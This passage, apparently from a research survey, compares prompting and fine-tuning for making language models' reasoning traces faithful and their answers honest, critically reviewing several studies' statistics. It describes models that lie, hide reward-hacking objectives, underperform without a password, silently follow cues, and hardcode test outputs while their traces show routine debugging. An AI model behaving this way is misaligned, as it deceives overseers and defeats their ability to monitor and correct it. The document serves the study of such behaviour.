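| Fine-tuning: bare question-answer pairs | 0.38 | 38% |
| Fine-tuning: unselected traces | 0.49 | 46% |
| Fine-tuning: most faithful traces | 0.51 | 43% |

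The margins are about 0.03 on each score and 5 percentage points on each accuracy. The untreated model scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the most faithful demonstrations and 0.51 for fine-tuning on the most faithful traces. The remaining rows cast doubt on whether both methods work and whether fine-tuning works better. Fine-tuning on unselected traces already reached 0.49, so selecting the faithful ones added just 0.02. Most of the gain seems to come from training on the model's own traces, whatever their scores.

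Selection mattered for demonstrations, since unselected traces left the score at 0.40. But question-answer pairs without any reasoning raised it to 0.44, which was not significantly different from 0.47 in the researchers' own test (p = 0.31). The amount of data also differed greatly, with a handful of examples used for demonstrations and a large part of a training set for fine-tuning. The remaining gap of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence of a difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning themselves.

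### What the appendix supports

Ley and colleagues conclude that both methods brought marginal improvements that did not carry over from one dataset to another. Their appendix supports this conclusion and reports a p-value for every treatment, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. They applied both methods to GPT-3.5 and Llama, which gives 48 comparisons with the untreated model for each method (eight collections, three datasets and two models).

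Five of the 48 demonstration comparisons and ten of the 48 fine-tuning comparisons show improvements with p-values below 0.05, and no comparison shows a decline at that level. If neither method had any effect, two or three results in each group would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Fine-tuning does better by this count, but the count depends heavily on GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, which accounts for four of the five demonstration results and six of the ten fine-tuning results. All the GPT-3.5 results on LogiQA use the same baseline measurement, the 0.40 in the table. If that measurement was low by chance, all of these improvements would look larger than they should.

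The appendix does not correct for the number of tests. A simple correction divides the significance threshold by 48, which lowers it to about 0.001. At that threshold, four fine-tuning results and no demonstration results remain significant. All four come from GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, and one of them is from the unselected traces.

Some statements in the main text don't match these tables. The text says that faithful demonstrations led to higher scores than their unselected counterparts, except for Llama on TruthfulQA. Of the 18 such pairs in the appendix, the faithful version scored higher in six, the same to two decimals in four, and lower in eight. The text also says that Llama lost about 20% in accuracy when fine-tuned for faithfulness on TruthfulQA. That loss appears only in comparison with the version fine-tuned on correct answers, which got 75% right. The untreated model got 56%, and the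 versions trained on traces got between 50% and 61%.

Demonstrations produced significant gains for GPT-4 in seven of 24 cases, more than for the smaller models, and six of the seven were on TruthfulQA. GPT-4's untreated early-answering score on TruthfulQA was 0.04, because it answered 90% of the questions correctly and rarely needed a reasoning trace to do so. Demonstrations raised the score to at most 0.11, and in five of the six cases accuracy fell to between 81% and 84%. Early-answering scores tend to rise when a model gets worse at answering without a trace, so these gains are weak evidence that the traces improved.

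Ley and colleagues also tried editing Llama's activations. They trained simple classifiers to find the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) whose activity best predicted a faithful trace, then shifted those heads' activations in the "faithful" direction. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness, and the best choice of heads and editing strength differed between datasets.

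### How a model without reasoning examples came first

The study's strangest result is for Llama on LogiQA. Fine-tuning on bare question-answer pairs raised its early-answering score from 0.41 to 0.65, while the eight versions fine-tuned on traces scored between 0.43 and 0.48. All eight differ from the bare-answer version with p-values that round to zero. Training data without traces cannot have taught the model to write more transparent ones, so the score must reflect something other than transparency.

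A score of 0.65 means that the probability of the final answer averaged 0.35 as the trace was fed in. LogiQA has four options, so guessing would give 0.25. For most of the trace, the fine-tuned model therefore gave its final answer little more probability than guessing would. One possible reason is that training on answers alone changed the model's immediate answers but not the answers it reaches after reasoning, so the two often disagree. Training may also have spread the model's probability more evenly over the options until the trace named one of them. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and neither would mean that the trace reveals more about why the model answered as it did.

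A high area over the curve shows that the final answer became likely only late in the trace. This can happen with good reasoning, but also with a series of irrelevant sentences followed by an answer. Two invented three-step traces illustrate this. In the first, the probability of the final answer rises steadily, from 0.3 before any reasoning to 0.5, 0.8 and 1. In the second, it stays at 0.3 through the first two steps and jumps to 1 when the last step states the answer. The area over the curve is 0.35 for the first trace and 0.58 for the second, even though the second trace's reasoning made no difference until the last step.

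GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 after the same treatment on the same dataset and came last. So the effect of bare answers doesn't always hold, and nobody should recommend them as a fix for unfaithful reasoning. But a treatment that has nothing to do with traces can change this score by 0.24, so a rise of 0.07 or 0.11 is poor evidence of transparency.

Other researchers have since cited the study as evidence that fine-tuning on faithful traces has limited value. *CASE* (2026) offers a structural reason. Fine-tuning on good traces improves the reasoning, but the model can still answer directly from the question without using the trace. On this view, a developer would have to train the model to base its answer on the trace as well as to write good traces.

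### Selecting faithful traces for newer models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, repeated the fine-tuning half of the Harvard idea with better controls. They used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with questions from LogiQA and from OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. For each question they sampled several reasoning traces, scored them with one faithfulness test, and kept the best and the worst.

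They then trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning imitated only the best trace, while direct preference optimisation raised the probability of the best trace relative to the worst. Averaged over all the tests, imitation improved faithfulness by 0.013 and preference training by 0.020, on measures where most scores can range from −1 to 1. Imitation sometimes made the scores worse. The researchers infer that making faithful traces more probable isn't enough, and that a model benefits from the contrast with unfaithful ones. The Harvard study's prompts and training data included no such contrast.

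Sun and colleagues trained a separate model on each test, so they could check whether training on one improved scores on the others. Among four tests that damage the trace (early answering, an inserted mistake, filler tokens and paraphrase), training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training a model to react to inserted mistakes lowered its paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. On OpenBookQA, a version of Llama trained on the filler-token test scored 0.167 on early answering, compared with 0.148 for the version trained on early answering itself and 0.121 for Llama without this training.

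When they read the traces, they found that most shared gains came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Before training, for example, one model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health while arguing that spa trips might not improve health. Fixing such incoherence is worthwhile, but it doesn't reveal any influence that the trace had left out. They deliberately excluded the cue test because, they argue, its results depend on how one identifies an acknowledgement. The study also has no in-context condition, so it provides some evidence of what selection and imitation can achieve but can't show whether demonstrations would achieve more.

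### The number and source of few-shot examples

McMillan and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations (or few-shot examples) in the prompt. They scored GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 70B and Llama 8B with the concept-level test, which compares the concepts that affect an answer with those that the explanation cites. They used two datasets, MedQA, which contains medical licensing questions, and BBQ, which describes two people from groups that face discrimination and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer.

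| Faithfulness score | BBQ, 0 examples | BBQ, 3 | BBQ, 10 | MedQA, 0 examples | MedQA, 3 | MedQA, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.613 | 0.509 | 0.489 | 0.169 | 0.205 | 0.206 |
| Llama 70B | 0.683 | 0.692 | 0.610 | 0.217 | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| Llama 8B | 0.658 | 0.649 | 0.682 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.282 |

The paper's abstract states that the quantity and quality of few-shot examples "significantly impact" faithfulness. This effect is hard to see in the table because each score rests on only 20 questions, with a 90% interval that extends about 0.3 in either direction. GPT-4.1-mini's score on BBQ falls from 0.613 to 0.489, but the intervals largely overlap (0.319 to 0.913 and 0.194 to 0.792). The largest difference between any two settings for one model is 0.143, for Llama 8B on MedQA, where the score drops with three examples and returns to its starting value with ten. Random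 variation could easily produce this pattern.

If the intervals narrow with the square root of the number of questions, as is usual, reducing them to ±0.05 would take about 720 questions per dataset. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the settings are equal. Every setting used the same 20 questions, so comparing them question by question might reveal differences that the separate intervals don't show. The published tables don't include this comparison.

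To test whether the source of the examples matters, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 70B use each other's demonstrations. Scores fell in three of four cases, by 0.020, 0.043 and 0.081, and rose in the fourth by 0.091, more than any of the falls. The researchers conclude that models explain themselves more faithfully after seeing examples in their own style. This may be right, and it fits the finding that weaker models learn best from solutions they have written themselves, but these four results don't establish it.

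Prompting style moved the scores further. In addition to the standard prompt to think step by step, McMillan and colleagues tried asking for an explanation after the answer, and asking for a reasoning trace followed by an answer that they evaluated separately. In another variant, they replaced the key concepts in a question with placeholders such as "[Location]", asked the model which ones it needed to see, and revealed only those before it answered. This should prevent a concept from influencing the answer unless the model asked for it. On BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.613 with the standard prompt, 0.561 with placeholders, 0.419 when it explained itself afterwards and 0.254 with the separately evaluated answer. Even the interval for the lowest score reaches 0.539, so it overlaps with the interval for the standard prompt.

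The closest thing to a fine-tuning condition is a comparison of instruction-tuned models with their base versions, the same models before their developer trained them to follow requests. On MedQA, the instruction-tuned Llama 70B scored 0.217 and its base version 0.084. For Llama 8B, the scores were 0.286 and 0.019. These differences are larger than most of those above, but the intervals are just as wide. The researchers are cautious about the result because base models write long, muddled explanations and change their answers erratically when a question changes, so a higher score may reflect better instruction-following more than a closer match between explanation and cause. The developer's training also didn't aim specifically at transparency, so the comparison doesn't test fine-tuning for transparent reasoning.

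### Training and prompting for honest answers

The AI developer Anthropic has published a much broader comparison of prompting with fine-tuning, although its subject is honesty in answers. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false. The researchers set up five situations in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude lie, and measured how often various techniques got a truthful response.

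In one situation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose. In another, the system prompt assigns the model a role that gives it a reason to lie. The other three use specially trained models. The first solves mathematics problems properly only if the prompt contains a password. The second follows encrypted instructions about style and denies that they exist. The third has a hidden objective, to exploit known flaws in the reward system used to train it, and has learned to conceal this.

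Wang and colleagues ruled out any technique that used knowledge of the five test situations. They built their fine-tuning data from about 10,000 invented system prompts that tell a model to deceive people, such as one in which an automotive adviser plays down dangerous faults. In half the data, a user asks whether the model has deceptive goals, and the model confesses. In the other half, the model has already given dishonest advice and admits this when asked. A model that becomes more honest in the test situations must therefore have generalised from quite different material.

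Honesty fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% in the untreated models to 52%, and adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code or ordinary web text had clearly less effect, so the gain doesn't come merely from disturbing a fragile habit of lying. The researchers chose harmful-intent questions that the untreated model always answered wrongly, which fixes its honesty rate on those questions at zero, so the 27% doesn't estimate how often Claude is honest in general.

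One of the techniques was few-shot prompting, with 128 demonstrations taken from the confession data that was also used for fine-tuning. This makes it one of the closest available comparisons between putting the same kind of material in the prompt and training on it. Few-shot prompting was the best prompting technique on its own, and variants of honesty fine-tuning were the best techniques overall. But when prompts were applied to a model already fine-tuned for honesty, the demonstrations helped less than some other prompts did. If the effects of examples and training added up on the log-odds scale, one would expect them to combine well. Perhaps the demonstrations added little to what the fine-tuned model had already learned from the same data, whereas the honest-only prompt gave it a new kind of instruction. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the prompt and fine-tuning again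 used very different amounts of data.

The model with the hidden objective is the most relevant of the five because it has to report something about itself, and all the techniques did worst on it. Honesty fine-tuning produced truthful responses 36% of the time and prompting 10%, one of the widest gaps in favour of fine-tuning. Drawing several responses narrows the gap. With the best prompt, at least one of four responses to a question was honest roughly as often as a single response from the best combination of training and prompting. That may be enough for an auditor who can check a confession, but someone who reads only one response can't tell whether it is honest.

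Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, ran a similar comparison on models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political subjects, rather than models trained to lie for an experiment. The Qwen3 models often say false things about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers collected 90 questions of this kind and more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers.

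Their demonstrations were 16 truthful answers that the censored model had written to general-knowledge questions. Their fine-tuning used honesty data similar to Anthropic's, on subjects unrelated to the censored ones. Both were among the most reliable techniques, along with a method that drops the usual chat format and has the model continue a plain document. None of them eliminated false answers. Casademunt and colleagues were surprised that using more than 16 demonstrations did not necessarily make the model more truthful. The belief-updating formula allows for diminishing returns, but not for additional examples that have no effect. This is therefore a second case, after worked solutions in mathematics, in which the formula seems to describe simple answers better than richer ones.

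### Honest answers and transparent traces

These honesty results do not necessarily carry over to reasoning traces. Researchers in both areas try to get a model to disclose something it would otherwise leave out of its output, but a method can improve honesty without making the reasoning more transparent, or the reverse.

The model in the earlier example follows a professor's opinion without mentioning it. If it now treats its answer as correct, it doesn't believe any of its statements to be false, so it hasn't lied by Anthropic's definition. It would pass an honesty test but fail the cue test. The model that follows encrypted instructions might write "I have a hidden instruction and I am supposed to deny it" in its trace, then deny it in its answer. Its trace would be transparent even though its answer is a lie.

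The tasks also differ in form. Honesty experiments usually ask the model a direct question, such as whether it has hidden goals, and a model can learn to answer such questions truthfully. To produce a transparent trace, a model has to mention what influenced it without being asked. This requires some access to those influences, whereas a censored model only has to state facts about the world that it already knows.

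Both honesty studies evaluated their techniques mainly with reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues switched it on for one side experiment, in which they gave the reasoning trace to another model that was trying to spot lies. They measured the probability that this judge rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful response, where 0.5 is chance. Seeing the trace raised this probability from 0.95 to 0.96 in the role-playing situation, from 0.80 to 0.84 with the encrypted instructions, and from 0.64 to 0.66 with the password. The traces evidently added little to what the judge could already tell from the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether an honesty technique would have helped, because Wang and colleagues didn't apply one to the reasoning.

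### Optimised prompts against reinforcement learning

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a preprint by Biddulph and Carroll that was revised in June 2026, compares what a person can read after a model has learned to cheat through reinforcement learning or prompt optimisation. Biddulph and Carroll used each method to improve a model's reward on tasks with a flawed reward function. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, while prompt optimisation changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message.

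The rewriting used a method from *GEPA* (2025). A language model reads records of how the current prompt performed, including feedback on what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt. This step is repeated many times. To avoid getting stuck on one line of revision, the method keeps every prompt that does best on at least some problems and chooses among these for the next round.

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks that reward cheating. The simplest resembles the cue test. Half of its multiple-choice questions come with a hint toward a wrong answer, and the model earns reward by following the hint when there is one. In the second task, simulated users ask about dubious theories, and the model earns more reward for agreeing with trusting users but not with sceptical ones. In the third, the model builds chains of linked words and then criticises its own work. An automatic grader reads the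 criticism, so admitting a weak link lowers the reward.

They then compared models that cheated at similar rates, checking whether the optimised prompts described the cheating strategy and whether the reasoning traces of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it. The prompts revealed the strategy more reliably on all three tasks, and a clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described it. One prompt for the second task listed signs that a user was a sceptic or a believer, and told the model to debunk theories for sceptics and confirm them for believers. After reinforcement learning on this task, the model sometimes acknowledged in its traces that a theory was false, but very rarely mentioned that its response depended on how trusting the user was.

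This is strong evidence about where the strategy becomes readable. A prompt is a single text that applies to every response, and if the weights haven't changed, it must contain whatever the optimiser has added, whereas a trace accompanies one response, and the reward may not depend on whether it discloses the strategy. The result doesn't show that the model writes more transparent traces when given the optimised prompt. The study also uses tasks that a model can cheat on without reasoning in writing, which puts the traces at a disadvantage in the comparison.

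In an editing experiment, another model deleted the sentences that described cheating. Cheating went down, and true performance generally improved because the useful instructions stayed in place. Biddulph and Carroll present this mainly as a way to repair a model, but it is also a causal check that most tests of reasoning traces lack, since it shows that the stated strategy was at least partly responsible for the behaviour. In a few cases, the deletion missed fragments that looked harmless but still led the model to cheat.

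Their method has other limits. In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimiser some of the reinforcement-trained model's responses narrowed the difference, even when those responses didn't include the model's reasoning. A prompt may also leave out cheating that the model already did before optimisation. This happened in an early version of the word-chain task, where the unoptimised model often skipped its self-criticism.

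The finding from instructions shouldn't be extended to demonstrations. Both are readable text, but a demonstration only gives an instance of a rule, without stating the rule unless its reasoning does. Suppose an optimiser could choose examples instead of writing sentences, and it chose ten questions whose answers all followed the hint. A model might pick up the pattern, while a person reading the prompt would see ten ordinary questions and would have to notice what they had in common.

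### What each comparison can show

None of these studies used the same transparent traces, in equal quantity, as demonstrations in the prompt and as fine-tuning data, and then measured how often the model reported held-out cues in its reasoning.

| Study | Change to the prompt | Change to the weights | Outcome measured | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ley and colleagues | A handful of the model's own traces, selected or not | Fine-tuning on traces from the same source | Early-answering score | Small, patchy gains, more often significant for fine-tuning, on a score that training without traces can raise further |
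| Sun and colleagues | None | Imitation of high-scoring traces, or preference training on pairs | Six faithfulness tests, without cues | Imitation alone helps little, and a gain on one test may not appear on another |
| McMillan and colleagues | 0, 3 or 10 examples, their source, and prompting style | Instruction-tuned against base models | Concept-level score on 20 questions per dataset | Possible effects of prompting style and instruction tuning, with too few questions to rank the settings |
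| Wang and colleagues | Honesty prompts, including 128 demonstrations | Fine-tuning on confessions | Honesty of answers | Fine-tuning generalises to unfamiliar lies, and some prompts add to it |
| Casademunt and colleagues | 16 truthful demonstrations and other prompts | Fine-tuning on general honesty data | Truth of answers on censored subjects | Both methods recover suppressed facts, neither completely |
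| Biddulph and Carroll | Optimised instructions | Reinforcement learning | Whether the prompt or the trace describes cheating | Written instructions reveal a learned strategy more reliably than traces do after reinforcement learning |

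## Experiments that train a model to report what influenced it

Several training experiments measure how often a model's reasoning traces report cues that were held out of training. These experiments can show how much fine-tuning increases the traces' transparency, and for which influences. None of them tests a model that is given transparent demonstrations in its prompt, so they can't show whether demonstrations would have worked equally well.

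### Verbalisation fine-tuning

The most direct approach is to train a model on reasoning traces that report a cue's influence. A model that almost never produces such traces can't supply the training examples, so Turpin and colleagues used another model to write them. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Their method, verbalisation fine-tuning, has five steps.

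1. They ask the model each question twice, once with a cue that points to a wrong answer and once without it.
2. They pick out the silent changes, where the cue changed the answer but the trace doesn't admit it.
3. For each of these, they take the trace that the model wrote without the cue. Claude 4 Sonnet edits it as lightly as possible, so that it names the cue as a reason and ends with the cued answer.
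4. Where the cue didn't change the answer, they keep the trace from the uncued prompt as it is. This teaches the model not to blame a cue that made no difference.
5. They pair all these traces with the cued prompts and fine-tune the model on them, mixing in some questions without cues.

The editing starts from the uncued trace because a cue often distorts the model's reasoning about the subject. One question concerned a state law against buying from companies that do business with Cuba. Without a cue, the model concluded that the law was unconstitutional. In the edited trace, it notes that its initial response suggested option B, considers whether the law might fit federal policy, and answers B because of that earlier response.

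The fine-tuning used two kinds of cue, chosen at random from seven. One was a black square next to an option. For the other, the researchers forced the model to begin with a wrong answer and then asked it to reason without relying on it. The five held-out cues were a professor's opinion, metadata containing an answer, code that checks for a particular answer, a message about unauthorised access, and an earlier copy of the question with a wrong label.

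Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward models for following cues. In 90% of the prompts, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model received a reward for giving that answer. The other prompts had no cue, and the model received a reward for the correct answer. The trace did not affect the reward. The researchers applied this training to the fine-tuned model, a model with no preparatory training, and a model they had already trained to ignore cues.

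| Average over the five held-out cues | Verbalisation rate before reinforcement learning | Verbalisation rate after | Silent cue-following before | Silent cue-following after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

The last two columns give the effective cue influence rate. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed cues at least 99% of the time, so they differed only in how often they verbalised the cue's influence. Before that stage, the fine-tuning had already generalised well to held-out cues, raising the verbalisation rate from 8% to 43%, compared with a rise from 1% to 54% on the two training cues.

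The five "held-out" cues were left out of the fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning, which used all seven, so the fine-tuned model had plenty of practice with them before the final test. Turpin and colleagues repeated the experiment with three cues left out of both stages. The models still came to follow these cues about 70% of the time, and the fine-tuned model reported doing so in 74% of those cases. Its rate of following cues without reporting them was 15%, compared with 63% for the unprepared model and 66% for the one trained to ignore cues. The 15% is a better guide than the 6% to how the model would handle a cue that nobody had anticipated. Even so, all seven cues are fairly similar, since each one singles out an option as the answer.

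The verbalisation rate rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward ignored the trace. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already talks about cues can more easily learn to exploit them by talking about them. A rough calculation from their averages shows how this could work. Before reinforcement learning, about 105 of every 1,000 responses from the fine-tuned model followed a held-out cue, and about 45 of these had traces that attributed the answer to the cue. About 27 of the other 895 had traces that did so wrongly. Ignoring answers that matched the cue by chance, 45 of the 72 traces that attributed the answer to the cue (63%) led to the rewarded answer, compared with 60 of the remaining 928 (6%). Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more probable, so it would have favoured traces that discussed the cue. In the unprepared model, silent cue-following was more than eleven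 times as common as acknowledged cue-following, which left few acknowledgements to reinforce.

### Teaching a model to ignore cues

A trace that omits an influence can also become more faithful if training removes that influence. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had the model answer a question without a cue, added a cue to the question, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response to the new prompt. The cue pointed to a random option, so it was sometimes right, and training did not favor avoiding the cued option. The method needs no answer key because the model's own uncued responses are the targets.

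They trained the model on one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer, and tested it on unfamiliar sets of questions. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. For the training cue, this fell from 23 to 3 percentage points, a reduction of 86%. Across eight held-out biases, including misleading examples in the prompt, it fell from 43 to 27 points, or 37%. Further training of any kind may account for part of that second drop, since a control model fine-tuned on its own responses to prompts without cues fell to 38 points. That leaves about 11 of the 16 points attributable to the consistency training itself.

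The training reduced some biases much more than others. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the original model abandoned a correct answer 50% of the time, and the trained model 17%. But the effect of an argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 to 59 points. When the model had to judge which of two texts was better, swapping their order changed its verdict almost as often as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training did little for this last bias because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. The training also worked less well when the data used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of many paraphrases, with a reduction of only 20% on held-out biases.

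The training did not make the traces more likely to disclose what had influenced the answer. The researchers read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue, and for most kinds of cue, no trace mentioned it. When the cue was the user's suggestion, the original model mentioned it in 4% of cases and the trained model in none. The training did reduce biased reasoning, so there was less influence to disclose. On MMLU, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer, which makes the bias hard for a reader to spot. The training reduced this to 15.1%.

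### Why the order reverses

In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, consistency training gave the lowest rate of following cues without acknowledging them before reinforcement learning, and the highest afterwards. This happened because the rate is the product of how often the model follows cues and how often it fails to acknowledge them when it does. The untreated model followed 10% of cues and acknowledged the cue in 8% of those cases. For that model, reducing the cue influence rate by one percentage point lowers the product by 0.92 points, while raising the verbalisation rate by one point lowers it by 0.10. When a model rarely follows cues, the best way to reduce unacknowledged influence is therefore to make it follow them even less.

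Reinforcement learning that rewards following cues raises the cue influence rate to nearly 100%, whatever training came before. The rate of silent influence then nearly equals the share of traces without an admission, so each extra percentage point of verbalisation lowers it by about one point. Consistency training had lowered the cue influence rate and made admissions rarer, and the reward reversed the first effect. Verbalisation fine-tuning had made admissions more common, which the reward did not discourage, because a model can follow every cue and admit every one.

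The better method therefore depends on whether the model will later be trained on a flawed reward. If not, consistency training is preferable because it leaves fewer silent errors and fewer wrong answers. Otherwise, a low verbalisation rate is a drawback, because a single report of a cue's influence may be enough to alert a developer to the flaw. After reinforcement learning, the unprepared model still reported the cue's influence in about one case in nine, while the model trained to ignore cues never did so for three of the held-out cues.

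Verbalisation fine-tuning lowered accuracy on uncued MMLU questions only slightly, from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 63%, compared with 65% for the model that had not had this fine-tuning. Turpin and colleagues note that their cues are simple enough for a model to exploit without written reasoning. On harder tasks, they warn, a model that has learned to discuss shortcuts in its traces might find some that it would otherwise have missed.

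### Counterfactual simulation training

Verbalisation fine-tuning trains a model to imitate edited traces. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead score a trace by whether it helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do in a different situation. Suppose a user suggests the answer "no" and the model answers "no". The simulator reads the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts how the model would answer without the suggestion. If the model would have said "yes", a trace that admits deferring to the user leads the simulator to the right prediction, while a trace that only argues for "no" misleads it. If the model would have said "no" anyway, a trace that claims it deferred to the user is false and misleads the simulator.

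When a trace misleads the simulator, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly, up to ten times. Training then raises the probability of the successful traces and lowers that of the misleading ones. The cycle runs for up to six rounds. Traces that change the simulator's prediction get extra weight, but too much weight can make the model follow more cues. A trace can usually improve the prediction only when a cue has changed the answer, so rewarding such traces heavily also rewards the model for being influenced by cues.

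Hase and Potts used gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight model from OpenAI, and three models from the Qwen3 family with up to 235 billion parameters. In most experiments, they trained on 1,000 two-option questions with six kinds of cue, and kept six other kinds for testing. They measured success with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced responses for which the simulator detects the influence, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced responses for which it correctly finds none. A model scores zero if it never reports an influence or if it always reports the cue as one.

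On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, training gpt-oss-120b raised its recall from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the G-mean on the training cues rose by 31 to 48 points. The SNLI recall and false-alarm rates imply a rise of about 58 points, which is outside that range, so the figures may come from different runs.

Cues that were absent from training are a harder test. On MMLU questions with such cues, the largest Qwen3 model's G-mean rose from 35% to 70%, and the smallest model's, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 35% to 61%. The gains also extended to unfamiliar subjects. After a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, was trained only on MMLU, its G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, one of which contains medical exam questions.

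Hase and Potts also tested whether a prompt could achieve the same result without training. They gave the largest Qwen3 model four different instructions. The best one, which described the simulation test, raised the G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The model could evidently already tell, to some extent, which cues had influenced it, and a few demonstrations might help most in such cases. But all the prompts were instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how demonstrations would have compared.

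In a comparison by its developers, counterfactual simulation training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b on MMLU by 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. The measure favours their method because it scores traces by the same kind of simulation that the method trains for. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, the stage at which verbalisation fine-tuning showed most of its benefit. Nobody knows yet whether the gains from counterfactual simulation training would persist through that stage.

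The method largely failed on cues against an option, such as a fake comment in the prompt that marks an answer as incorrect. These cues changed the largest Qwen3 model's answer 18% of the time, almost as often as cues in favour of an option (22%). Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. The model had trained on these cues and learned its training examples perfectly, so a lack of relevant examples can't explain the failure. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

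Hase and Potts also replaced the cues with more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. A model can't easily anticipate which change the simulator will face. With these changes, training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about two points, and on two of four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative traces. They trained separate models for cues and for general changes, and found no transfer from one to the other. The large gains apply to a fairly narrow kind of influence, where a visible part of the prompt recommends an answer.

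### Steering learning through the trace

A third approach trains a model without showing it any examples of admissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) starts from the observation that a prompt can affect an answer either directly or by shaping the reasoning trace, which then shapes the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens both routes, because a model earns the same reward whether it copies a hint straight into its answer or works with the hint in its trace.

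Jia and colleagues leave the responses and rewards unchanged but alter how training updates the weights from them. One version, the update mask, prevents the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt in the computation that produces the weight update, so they have to rely on the trace. Another, the CoT gradient, lets only the computation at the trace's tokens contribute directly to the update. A third blocks the learning signal along the direct route from prompt to answer. A fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, which makes relying on it directly less useful.

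To test unseen cues, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 validation problems. The model followed these hints about equally often after ordinary reinforcement learning and after the CoT gradient. During ordinary training, however, the model became less and less likely to mention in its traces the hints it followed. With the CoT gradient, explicit mentions held steady, so on this stricter measure the method prevented a loss of transparency but did not increase it. A looser measure of mention levelled off at around 90%.

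In a second experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and earned their reward by passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Nearly all of the smaller model's solutions passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described routine debugging and almost never showed the table. With three of the four methods, the table appeared in the trace far more often, although the models didn't cheat any less. Blocking the learning signal along the direct route made little difference.

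A trace can carry information to the answer without naming the source of that information. Jia and colleagues set three requirements: the trace must determine the answer, the prompt must add nothing once the trace is known, and changing the trace must change the answer. The trace in the professor example gives reasons for option A without mentioning the professor, and it could still meet all three requirements.

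Their measures share this weakness. In an arithmetic experiment, the prompt included a professor's guess as a hint, and a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the guessed number. A trace that reached that number would therefore count even if it never referred to the professor. To check whether the mentions mattered, the researchers changed the hint either in the prompt or in the trace and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the copy in the prompt increasingly outweighed the copy in the trace, while with three of the four methods the copy in the trace mattered about as much or more. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the trace, but it doesn't show that the trace would tell a reader why the model chose that number.

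### What ordinary fine-tuning does to faithfulness

Developers fine-tune most models for reasons other than transparency, and this can weaken the link between a model's reasoning trace and its answer. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exams, commonsense reading questions or grade-school mathematics. Only the mathematics training responses contained reasoning. They then ran versions of the early-answering, filler and paraphrase tests on the models.

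After training on the medical or commonsense questions, Llama more often gave the same answer when most of the trace was missing, which means its answers depended less on its reasoning. This happened with low-rank adapters of three different sizes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. A simpler possibility for GPT-4 is that its answers already depended little on its reasoning. Even before fine-tuning, it usually gave the same answer after only a quarter of the trace.

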